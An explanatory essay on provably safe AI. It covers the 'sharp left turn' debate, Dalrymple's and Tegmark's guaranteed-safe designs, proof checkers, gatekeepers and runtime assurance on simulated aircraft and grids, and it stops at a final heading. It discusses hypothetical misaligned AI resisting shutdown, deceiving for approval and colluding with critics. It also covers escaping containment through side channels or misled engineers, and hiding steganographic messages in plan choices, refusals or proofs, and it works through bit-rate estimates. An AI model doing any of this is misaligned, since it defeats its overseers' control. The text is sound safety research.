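# Provable safety and verified world models when AI capabilities outrun trained values

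## What problem are provable-safety designs meant to avoid?

Provable-safety designs would control powerful AI systems with mathematical proofs. People write a description of the relevant part of the world and a rule about which effects on it are acceptable. An AI's output takes effect only after a program has checked a proof that the output obeys the rule. Engineers have long worked this way on some aircraft controllers and operating-system components. These designs would extend the practice to AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

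AI companies today rely mainly on training to make their models safe. A developer rewards a model for helpful and harmless answers until it gives them reliably, and then tests it. The model ends up with a trained disposition, which is a learned tendency to behave in some way that nobody has written down or proved. Tests cover only the situations that testers thought to try. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

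### The sharp left turn

A more serious worry than gaps in testing, which developers can patch as they appear, is that trained dispositions might hold up well for years and then fail all at once when an AI becomes much more capable. The best-known version comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects some team eventually to build a system whose skills carry over to physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in the hardest parts of those fields, and well enough for the system to threaten the world more or less on its own. This spread of an AI's skills to domains far from those it was trained on is called capability generalization. Soares expects that alignment, the match between what the system pursues and what its developers wanted, would not carry over in the same way. He calls the point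 where this happens the sharp left turn.

His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped human ancestors for one result, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not to pass on their genes, but in their environment those drives served genetic fitness well enough. Humans then acquired general reasoning, which let them reach the Moon even though selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering. It also let them understand genetic fitness and aim at it deliberately, but they instead invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

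Soares attributes the problem to an asymmetry between skills and goals. Many training tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so training on almost any of them pushes a system toward the same general competence. But good reasoning serves any goal equally well, and nothing similar pushes a system toward the goal its developers intended. In a passage quoted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the asymmetry in terms of errors. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects. But a goal that matches the developers' goal in every training case and differs elsewhere causes no failures during training, so nothing corrects it.

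Greater capability could also weaken dispositions that had seemed secure. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so the more clearly it reasons, the more reason it has to resist being switched off. Soares imagines a company that has trained its AI to let operators remove it from games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly, with good results on every test. After a sharp jump in the AI's capabilities, its training to accept shutdown stops working, even though its training against wishful thinking still holds.

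This claim rests on one historical case and a theory of intelligence. Soares admits that it is awkward to test. He thinks that good answers to moral questions do not count against it, and that most of the evidence that could give early warning is already available. He calls it inconvenient that people who doubt the claim now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

In a follow-up post, Soares turned the claim into a test for other researchers' plans, asking them to explain why their safety property would survive the jump in capabilities when other desirable properties do not. He applied it to several proposals in imagined dialogues, warning that he might be misrepresenting the people in them. Training an AI to be truthful fails his test because nobody has said why truthfulness should last better than any other trained goal. Training a second system to report what the first one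 knows also fails. Either the second system can't read the first one's new concepts, or it becomes just as capable and someone has to explain why it stays honest. Soares objects to Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services because he thinks it tries to avoid the problem and will be too slow to matter.

A provable-safety design could in principle address this problem, because its safety property depends on a check outside the AI. Soares expects little from the idea. In a footnote to the 2022 post, he calls the search for provable guarantees about such systems "silly" and says he would count one as safe if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%.

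Other researchers reject the premise. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. For most of evolutionary history, whatever an animal learned in its lifetime was lost when it died. A human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, and once culture could pass on even a ten-thousandth of the result, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so they can't get a comparable gain by starting to preserve it. Pope allows that AI could still advance quickly by doing AI research, but expects alignment techniques to carry over with ordinary engineering effort. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, goes further and argues that alignment is likely to generalize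 better than capabilities because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. A person can object to a super-plague without knowing how to make one, and the reward models that score an AI's answers during training are often much smaller than the AI itself. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies that an AI may fully understand what its supervisors want and still not act on it. Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how the AI will work. If people stay involved at each step, they can say what they want as new options appear, and the optimists have a good case. If AI systems generate ideas, select among them and build on the results without supervision, they keep changing their own circumstances, much as humans did, and their original motives may not keep up with those changes. Byrnes leans toward pessimism, with considerable doubt.

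### What a proof about a program covers

A safety method that did not depend on who is right would be worth having. The proposed basis for such a method is formal verification, the practice of proving that a program meets a specification, with every step explicit enough for a machine to check.

A small program can show how to prove that code meets its specification. The program takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, adds them, halves the sum and rounds down. Its specification is that whenever *a* ≤ *b*, the result *m* satisfies *a* ≤ *m* ≤ *b*. Since *a* ≤ *b*, adding *a* to both sides gives 2*a* ≤ *a* + *b*, and adding *b* to both sides gives *a* + *b* ≤ 2*b*. Halving both inequalities gives *a* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *b*. Rounding down cannot take the middle value below *a*, because *a* is a whole number.

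If a computer stores each number in 32 binary digits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of numbers. A machine that tested a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to test them all. The proof covers every pair in a few lines, including pairs that no tester would have thought of.

A program that averages *a* and *b* by computing (*a* + *b*)/2 can be proved correct for ideal whole numbers, which have no upper limit, and still fail on a computer. The largest number that fits in 32 binary digits, with one digit kept for the sign, is 2,147,483,647. If *a* and *b* are both two billion, their sum is too large, and on most hardware it wraps around to a negative number, so the program returns −147,483,648. Every step of the proof is valid, but the computer doesn't use the arithmetic that the proof assumes. An attempt to prove the program correct for 32-bit arithmetic would have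 failed at the addition and shown the programmer the fault. This is a small example of the model gap, the difference between the mathematical model in a proof and the world.

The specification is also incomplete. A program that ignores *b* and always returns *a* satisfies it, though anyone who asked for this program presumably wanted a midpoint. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people meant. Formal verification establishes only that this program, in this model, meets this specification, so it closes neither gap.

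A formal proof lets people accept work from a source that nobody trusts. It is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A program can check the proof by confirming each step in turn. This takes no insight, and it does not matter who found the proof or why. Finding a proof can take enormous ingenuity, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one, which is short enough for people to read closely. If an incompetent or hostile prover submits a false proof, at least one step breaks a rule and the checker rejects it. People then need to trust only the checker, the computer it runs on, the axioms and the statement being proved.

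Evidence of this kind is a proof certificate, which shows that a property holds and can be checked by a small trusted program. It need not look like a textbook proof. For example, two smaller numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number certify that it is not prime. Finding them may be infeasible, but checking them takes one multiplication. Certificates are central to *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a research program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The program proposes to let opaque AI systems do the hard searching and a simple checker make the decision. In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple adds that such a checker is much harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases.

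### Guaranteed-safe AI

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, gathers several such proposals under the name guaranteed-safe AI, or GS AI. The designs in this family share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model. A system counts as GS AI if the three together give it a quantitative safety guarantee and meet these criteria:

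1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on a probability or an assurance that improves toward certainty with more computation.
3. The world model covers every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification, and where feasible it overapproximates them conservatively.

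The last criterion refers to a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If nothing unsafe can happen in the model, nothing unsafe can happen in reality. The extra possibilities don't make the system less safe, but they may cause the verifier to reject safe plans.

"Quantitative" leaves room for proofs about chance. Dalrymple's program plan uses a guarantee of roughly this form:

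for every *C* in *I*: P(the system's course becomes unsafe, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*

Here *I* is the set of all plausible starting conditions and *p* is a risk that people have agreed to accept. The bound has to hold for each starting condition, including the worst, whereas an ordinary evaluation estimates an average over questions someone chose. One specification in the plan allows a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing.

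The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. Informal testing scores 1, and automated searches for failures fall in the middle. It calls for at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

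Ordinary software verification can often do without the world model, unlike the other two components. The midpoint program's specification covers only its inputs and outputs. Harm happens after the output acts on something, so a proof about harm needs a description of what the output acts on.

### One plan through the gate

Dalrymple's plan suggests electricity grids as one of the first uses. Operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and this balancing cost £7 billion in Britain over 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024). Learning systems might do it more cheaply. But a lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting one promising kind, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of an Oxford project that applies the idea to small, local sources of flexibility.

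We can follow a single output from start to finish in a toy power grid, where one town draws power from two plants. The distant plant is cheap, and its power arrives over a line that can carry up to 100 megawatts. The local plant is expensive, produces 0 to 80 megawatts, and automatically supplies whatever demand the distant plant doesn't meet. Forecasters expect demand to stay between 140 and 160 megawatts over the next few minutes. These facts are the world model, which treats every level of demand in that range as possible without predicting which will occur. The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 megawatts and that supply always equals demand.

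An AI whose task is to cut costs proposes running the distant plant at 110 megawatts. The verifier finds that this would overload the line, so the plan is blocked by the gatekeeper, the component that lets an output take effect only if the verifier accepts it. The AI then proposes 70 megawatts. The line can carry that, but at a demand of 155 megawatts the local plant would have to supply 85, which is more than it can produce. The verifier returns that case as a counterexample. The AI's third proposal is 95 megawatts. The line can carry this too, and the local plant must supply between 45 and 65 megawatts, depending on demand, which is always within its limits. This argument is the certificate. The checker confirms it, and the gatekeeper sends the plan to the plants.

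A real grid has thousands of lines, so the verifier may run out of time. Dalrymple's plan handles this by pairing the AI with a simple, trusted backup controller. Before letting any action through, the verifier must show that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can recover from the present state. The whole run is safe by induction, because the grid starts in a recoverable state and every action that passes leaves it in one.

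The guarantee holds only if demand stays within the forecast range. If a heat wave pushes demand to 190 megawatts, the two plants can supply only 175 under the approved plan, and part of the town loses power even though the proof is still valid. Designers therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, in this case by comparing measured demand with the forecast range. In the ARIA interview of November 2025, Dalrymple, then the program's director, said its scope would widen from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Nora Ammann now directs the program, and its current plan begins with cybersecurity, though grid dispatch remains a possible application. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications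 and assumptions around them, which people must audit with particular care.

### The network and its output

The verifier in the toy example worked with only one number, 95, so no one had to look inside the AI. This would have been true even if the AI were a neural network with a trillion parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a guarantee about an output holds even if the system that produced it remains uninterpretable.

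Proving that the network itself is safe is a much larger task. The proof would have to follow the network's own arithmetic and show that it produces a safe plan for *every* state of the grid it might encounter. Ammann concedes that finding such a proof directly may not be tractable for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She proposes certificates that AI systems learn to construct. The classic model for these is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a checker can confirm that the quantity always falls, nobody has to calculate every path the system might take.

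The program's original plan included both proving properties of the network and checking its outputs. A proof about the network is done once, before deployment, and adds no work while the grid is running. Checking outputs requires a new proof for every plan, under time pressure, and one plan passing is no evidence that the next will.

The line between the two also depends on what the AI produces. A dispatch plan is a short list of numbers that applies for a few minutes. If the AI instead writes a program for the grid's computers, that program is a single output, but the proof has to cover every input it could receive, as it did for the midpoint program. If the AI designs a new neural network to run the grid, checking the output means proving something about a neural network.

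## Why might a checked proof hold where trained values fail?

If the sharp left turn comes, a trained disposition that passed every test may still fail. A proof about every situation in a model does not depend on such tests. Dalrymple (2023) argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* that a property can fail wherever nobody has tested it, and that only an argument about the whole space of possibilities can rule this out.

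A checked proof doesn't depend on a theory of how the AI might go wrong. Researchers have named many possible mechanisms, such as an AI behaving well in training only so that its developers release it. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted in December 2022 under the name davidad, treats them as different explanations of the same danger, capable but unwanted behavior in new situations. A proof that an output meets the specification rules out that behavior within the world model, whichever mechanism would have caused it.

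Proofs could also remove an incentive to deceive. When training rewards human approval, an AI can get more approval by misleading people, and it may get better at this as it becomes more capable. Being persuasive doesn't help an AI satisfy a correct proof checker.

Soares asks why any safety property should survive a jump in capabilities when others do not. Proponents of provable safety can answer that they rely on a property of a plan and a model of the world, neither of which changes when the AI that wrote the plan becomes smarter.

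### From separate roles to a proof checker

Part of the design comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which involves no proofs. In this model, some AI systems propose many plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines. Drexler contrasts this with the single agent that people who discuss AI risk usually imagine, which has its own goals, makes plans nobody else can read, and carries them out. A highly capable model could fill any of the roles, because dividing them does not limit competence. Drexler expects the arrangement to make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

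Using AI critics to review a planner's proposals still relies on trained dispositions, because the critics might side with the planner. Dalrymple finds Drexler's case against such collusion convincing for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but expects that two superintelligent systems set against each other would probably collude. The Open Agency Architecture took its name and many of its ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). The architecture adds a formal check that a plan cannot pass by winning over a critic.

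The architecture separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. People have to understand the world model but not the plans. This makes the requirement easier to meet, because a model can be much simpler than the best plan within it. For example, the rules of Go are easy to learn, even though nobody fully understands how the strongest Go programs play. Dalrymple would let AI systems learn about the world, discard whatever people cannot understand, and plan with the rest.

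The plan rests on four hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can obtain a world model they fully understand and that is accurate enough to end the "acute risk period", when someone's unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable conditions that would make human survival very likely if a plan met them all, and that some feasible plan meets them. Kolly and Segerie pass on Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

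The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that a verifier will be able to reliably bound how well an AI's plan meets those conditions, and that this will become practical soon enough for developers to adopt it. The last is the time-bounded optimization thesis, that developers can train AI systems to pursue goals that expire. If the reward turns negative after a deadline, a system that seeks reward has a reason to stop on time. Dalrymple calls this a shutdown timer, as opposed to a shutdown button, which a system may resist. On its own, this thesis would make safety depend again on what training leads a system to pursue. The overall plan depends less on the thesis if the specification also requires the system to shut down and the verifier checks that it will.

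Dalrymple thought that if any of the four assumptions were false, people would discover this before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for model checking, because a verifier that cannot finish approves no plan. It is less clear for scientific and deontic sufficiency. A verifier will accept a valid proof about a world model that leaves out something important, and people may notice the omission only once the plan is running.

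### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the broadest case in *Provably safe systems*, which treats every powerful AI as a possible adversary and looks for protections that no adversary could defeat. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something physically impossible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not just that a judge could be persuaded.

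In their design, AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification. People control the specification, with AI assistance, and no AI writes the proof checker. Secure hardware will not run any program that lacks a valid proof. They apply this design to the example of a terrorist group that wants AI to help it make and spread a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules would refuse to produce unsafe ones, and the chips would not run an uncertified replacement. DNA synthesizers would not start without a proof of safety, and neither would the drones needed to disperse the virus.

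Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs that run to be mostly ordinary software, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They think networks succeed because they learn well, and that conventional code could do the same work once the learning is over. An AI might write down what it has learned as code, or a second AI might study the first one's network and extract the algorithms. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be so capable that it would come too late. In a later talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. If so, greater capability would make this part of the design easier.

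"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be controlled only through provable safety. Its argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, the paper argues, a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one will use it.

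This argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the subtitle. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find or write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that there is a flaw. There may also be flaws that greater intelligence does not help anyone exploit. For example, a lock might open only to one random code of 256 binary digits and shut permanently after ten wrong guesses. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never open it, because a guess might be right, but the chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁶ and greater intelligence does not improve it. People can prove a bound on that probability, and Tegmark and Omohundro list better methods for proving such bounds among the problems they want researchers to solve.

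The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, accepts probabilistic guarantees and presents provable safety as one part of a portfolio. Its appendix defines guaranteed-safe AI formally. Let *S* be the set of possible states of the world and *A* the set of actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, given everything the system has observed and done so far. The specification gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 relative to a world model, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies if:

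*V*(π, *m*) lies within a permitted range

The definition covers what the policy does, but not its training or the aims of whatever AI produced it. This formalizes the claim that the guarantee holds regardless of that AI's aims. However, the definition assumes that *A* contains everything the system can do.

### Six premises

The proponents' argument needs six premises:

1. A proof's validity does not depend on who produced it.
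2. Every route from the AI to the world passes through the gatekeeper.
3. The world model covers every effect that matters to the specification.
4. The specification captures what matters to people.
5. Checking is affordable.
6. Systems without a gatekeeper do not make the gatekeeper irrelevant.

If all six premises are true, people can use a very capable AI safely without knowing what it wants. The last premise is needed because a safe system does not protect anyone from an unsafe one elsewhere. The argument avoids Soares's worry only if the premises remain true as AI becomes more capable.

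An AI's growing capability doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. But an AI that is good at finding proofs is probably also good at finding bugs in the checker. In the 2023 list, Dalrymple proposes verifying the checker as well. No further checkers are needed after that, because people can do this last verification by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean.

An AI can help the verifier without influencing its verdict. Dalrymple's plan uses algorithms such as branch-and-bound, which rely on good guesses for speed but not for correctness. Suppose the verifier must show that *x*(1 − *x*) never exceeds 0.3 for any *x* between 0 and 1. It can get a crude upper bound by multiplying the largest possible value of *x* by the largest possible value of 1 − *x*. Over the whole range this gives 1 × 1 = 1, which is too high, so the verifier splits the range and bounds each piece separately. Between 0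 and 0.25 the bound is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is low enough. Pieces near the middle need to be smaller. Sixteen equal pieces are enough, but so are eight pieces of well-chosen sizes. An AI that suggests where to split can therefore halve the work, or waste time if its advice is malicious, but it can't make the verifier accept a false bound, because the verifier calculates every bound itself.

The premises about the world model and the specification come under more strain. One commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post pointed out that any system that can find a plan satisfying the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. A strong planner searches more widely than a weak one, so it is more likely to come across an error in the world model, and a plan that exploits the error can look better in the model than any plan that doesn't.

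Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for a plan of 100 steps and 37% for a plan of 10,000. People will give more capable systems longer tasks, which raises *n*, and stronger search for plans that exploit the model's errors could raise *ε*. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, limits the design to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The specification has a similar weakness, because a rule that separates good plans from bad ones among those people have thought of may fail for a plan nobody imagined.

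More capable AI can find harder proofs but also produces more complicated plans that need them, so capability can make checking easier or harder. Greater capability clearly makes the premise about systems without a gatekeeper harder to satisfy. As AI becomes more useful, developers may lose more by restricting it, and an unrestricted system can do more damage. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by having every piece of powerful hardware run only when given a proof. Dalrymple's list calls for nearly worldwide limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them. Both proposals would need extensive political agreement to work.

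### Routes around the gatekeeper

A smarter AI is also better at finding routes around the gatekeeper that its designers missed. Researchers worked on this problem long before guaranteed-safe AI, under the name "AI boxing". Most boxing proposals restrict the kinds of channels through which an AI can act, for example by only letting it answer questions. Dalrymple and colleagues say their design differs because the gatekeeper verifies what comes through the channel. But the guarantee still depends on closing the other channels, and they leave open which boxing methods developers should use to do that.

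Under the formal definition, an AI that finds another way to affect the world has taken an action outside *A*, so a proof about the actions in *A* does not apply to it. Developers could enlarge *A* to include such actions, in line with the paper's aim that the world model cover all relevant effects. They would then have to model the computer that runs the AI and the people who work with it.

The computer matters because running software has physical effects, changing how much power the machine draws, what radio waves it gives off and how long it takes to answer. Ammann also relays critics' objection that a proof about a machine is useless if the actual machine differs from the one in the proof. She replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, though people would still need assurance that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Dalrymple would verify the computing environment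 before training a dangerous model in it, strictly control who can get near the machines, and have the machines erase their secrets if someone breaks in. Dalrymple considers measures like these roughly sufficient. Tegmark and Omohundro note that if hardware destroys its own data or components when it detects an attack, an adversary can disable it by triggering that response.

An AI could also cause harm through the people who read its output. An engineer who reads its explanation of a plan might believe something false and act on it, and the gatekeeper would have checked only the plan. Dalrymple's remedy is to accept no argument from a superintelligent system except a proof that a particular plan satisfies a particular specification in a particular model. Arguments about what people should want belong in the drafting of the specification, where AI assistants may help only if they are no smarter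 than humans. This would rule out many popular uses of AI. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

### Leaving the AI only one answer

A plan can pass every check and still carry a hidden message. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography. In the toy power grid with two plants, the distant plant can safely run at any level from 80 to 100 megawatts. If the AI may set that level to the nearest watt, it has about 20 million provably safe plans to choose from. Each choice can carry log₂(20,000,000) ≈ 24 bits, enough for three characters of text. With a new plan every five minutes, the AI could send more than 800 characters a day to an accomplice who measures the plant's output.

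Ammann proposes to close this channel by also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. Let *S*(*x*) mean that plan *x* accomplishes the task and meets the safety specification. The AI then has to prove:

*S*(*x*), and for every *y*, if *S*(*y*) then *y* = *x*

This means the AI can only give the one right answer or decline, so each decision carries at most one bit. In the toy grid, the operators could ask for the cheapest safe plan to the nearest megawatt. That plan is 100 megawatts, since any lower setting uses more of the expensive local power and any higher one overloads the line. The AI could still send a message slowly through its pattern of refusals. If the operators replace any system that declines more than 1% of the time, 288 requests a day can carry about 23 bits, or a little under three characters.

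The AI could also hide a message in the certificate, because most true statements have many valid proofs and it can choose among them. To prevent this, the checker would have to withhold the proof and release only the verdict and the plan. This conflicts with the top level of the verifier scale, where people can read the proof, although a proof short enough to read leaves less room for a message. The gatekeeper would also have to release answers on a fixed schedule, because their timing could otherwise carry information.

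Requiring a unique answer takes away the AI's freedom to choose a bad plan, but the requirement is hard to meet. Someone has to define the task so exactly that only one answer fits, with a rule for breaking ties. This is possible for a setting on a power plant, but hard to imagine for a vaccine or a bridge. Proving that no other answer is as good can also be much harder than proving that one answer is safe. Making the answer unique by asking for the best one can make the consequences of a modeling error worse, because the best plan often lies at the very edge of what the model allows. The cheapest safe plan in the toy grid loads the line to exactly 100 megawatts. If hot weather has reduced the line's real capacity to 98, this plan overloads it, but a more expensive setting of 95 would have been fine.

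Ammann's weaker option is to allow several solutions but cap the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average number of bits it carries. Dalrymple's 2023 list includes a related measure that would limit and penalize the complexity of plans so that they can't contain the large messages an AI might need to get a copy of itself out.

Limiting the AI's choice can also limit how much harm it does by choosing badly. Suppose that one in every billion plans that pass the check would cause serious harm that the specification fails to exclude. Trusted software draws 1,000 passing plans at random and the AI picks one, a choice that carries about 10 bits of information. The chance that the set contains any harmful plan is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. This bound holds however capable or hostile the AI is. If the AI can choose from a billion plans (about 30 bits), the bound rises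 to 100%. For hard problems, though, trusted software usually cannot draw from the plans that pass, because people need the AI to find even one.

### Containment without alignment

These measures would be unnecessary if people could rely on the AI's good intentions. Ammann describes guaranteed-safe AI as high-security containment that does not aim to change an advanced system's goals. The AI inside may be wholly misaligned. It might want to escape, and might supply valid proofs only because nothing else gets through. Dalrymple writes that the approach could work even if AI systems never valued people for their own sake. A superhuman system could still use all its abilities inside the box, as long as only verified plans for limited tasks over limited periods leave the box.

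Containment provides less than alignment would, because a contained AI may exploit an important omission in its instructions, while a well-aligned AI could notice the omission and act accordingly. In the 2022 post, Dalrymple preferred AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but feared that the research needed for this would not succeed before someone built dangerous AI. The Open Agency Architecture was meant to prevent a catastrophe in the meantime, and Dalrymple expected people to eventually need something more ambitious.

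Dalrymple also anticipated Soares's complaint that the plan avoids the central problem of alignment, and accepted it if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. A commenter on the post replied that the central problem is the less ambitious one of building a system that gains understanding people don't have, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing them. The commenter suspected that such proposals risk moving the dangerous ability from one component to another without dealing with it.

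Dalrymple responded that the world model would mostly consolidate existing science. Superhuman ingenuity would go into the engineering, and the resulting plans would have to pass the verifier. If this is right, the gatekeeper checks the products of the most dangerous thinking before they are used. But if building the world model also takes insight that people lack, an AI will have to supply it. That AI's work would then affect every later verification without being checked by the gatekeeper, because a verifier takes its world model as given.

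## Where have such guarantees worked on physical machines?

Engineers already have world models for many machines, so they don't need a superhuman AI to supply one. For example, the equations that describe how an F-16 flies are in a textbook, and a proof can start from them. Control engineers have long put controllers they don't trust behind safety checks based on such equations. Their work is the best existing evidence for provable safety, although nearly all the recent results come from simulations.

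A related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot, who may have passed out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup controller as a fixed maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The untrusted controller here is a human, and the system responds the same way whatever caused the dive. But it depends on a stored terrain map and a prediction of the aircraft's path, so an error in either could make it fail.

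### Keeping a way back

Auto GCAS and the toy power grid with its trusted backup are both examples of the simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses between a main controller and a backup. Engineers traditionally have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard for complicated machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Both controllers can be unverified neural networks, and only the decision module has to be correct.

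The decision module always holds a stored plan, which is a list of commands that would keep the machine safe forever if it carried them out in order and then kept repeating the last one. A drone's plan might be to fly to the nearest landing site and stay there. At each time step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a list of commands that starts with that one and then brings the machine to safety.
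3. The decision module uses the world model to check whether the whole list is permanently safe.
4. If the list passes, it becomes the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the list.

The proof of safety is by induction, as it was for the toy grid. After each command, the rest of a safe plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it, whatever the two controllers propose.

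Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew toward its center. For the backup, they used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original ACAS Xu controller was a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, so engineers compressed it into small networks, which became a standard test for neural network verification. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of individual ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. For example, they proved that, under certain conditions, a network never outputs an all-clear advisory when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead.

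Such a proof covers a single advisory, but whether aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. For example, the networks' designers assumed that an aircraft starts turning at once, but a real one has to roll first. In a test with three aircraft using the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module enforcing a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The largest test had 15 aircraft, and describing the system at any moment took 240 numbers. With the networks alone, there was a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

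That half-foot margin would mean little in real flight, because the decision module checked each plan with the same flight model that governed the simulated aircraft, so these tests had no model gap. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the module allowed for sensor errors and small disturbances to the robots' motion by calculating every position the robots might reach. This calculation took about two milliseconds. However, the robots' equations were linear, and Mehmood and colleagues considered the same calculation intractable for large nonlinear systems.

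### Shields

A shield works out which actions are safe in each state and prevents the controller from taking any others. Researchers use shields mostly in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error and some errors could wreck a machine. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) distinguishes shields that operate during training from those added to a finished controller. In both cases, designers want the shield to intervene as little as possible.

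*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses a simple rule for this. If the controller proposes an action *a* in state *x*, and *U*(*x*) is the set of safe actions there, the machine carries out:

the *u* in *U*(*x*) that minimizes ‖*a* − *u*‖

In the toy power grid, the distant plant's safe settings run from 80 to 100 megawatts. A shield would lower a proposed setting of 110 to 100, raise one of 70 to 80, and leave one of 95 unchanged.

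*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. The unshielded agent learned its task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training. Agents behind shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents and still earned high rewards early on. However, the grid world is small enough for a computer to calculate the risk of every action in every state.

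### Learned certificates

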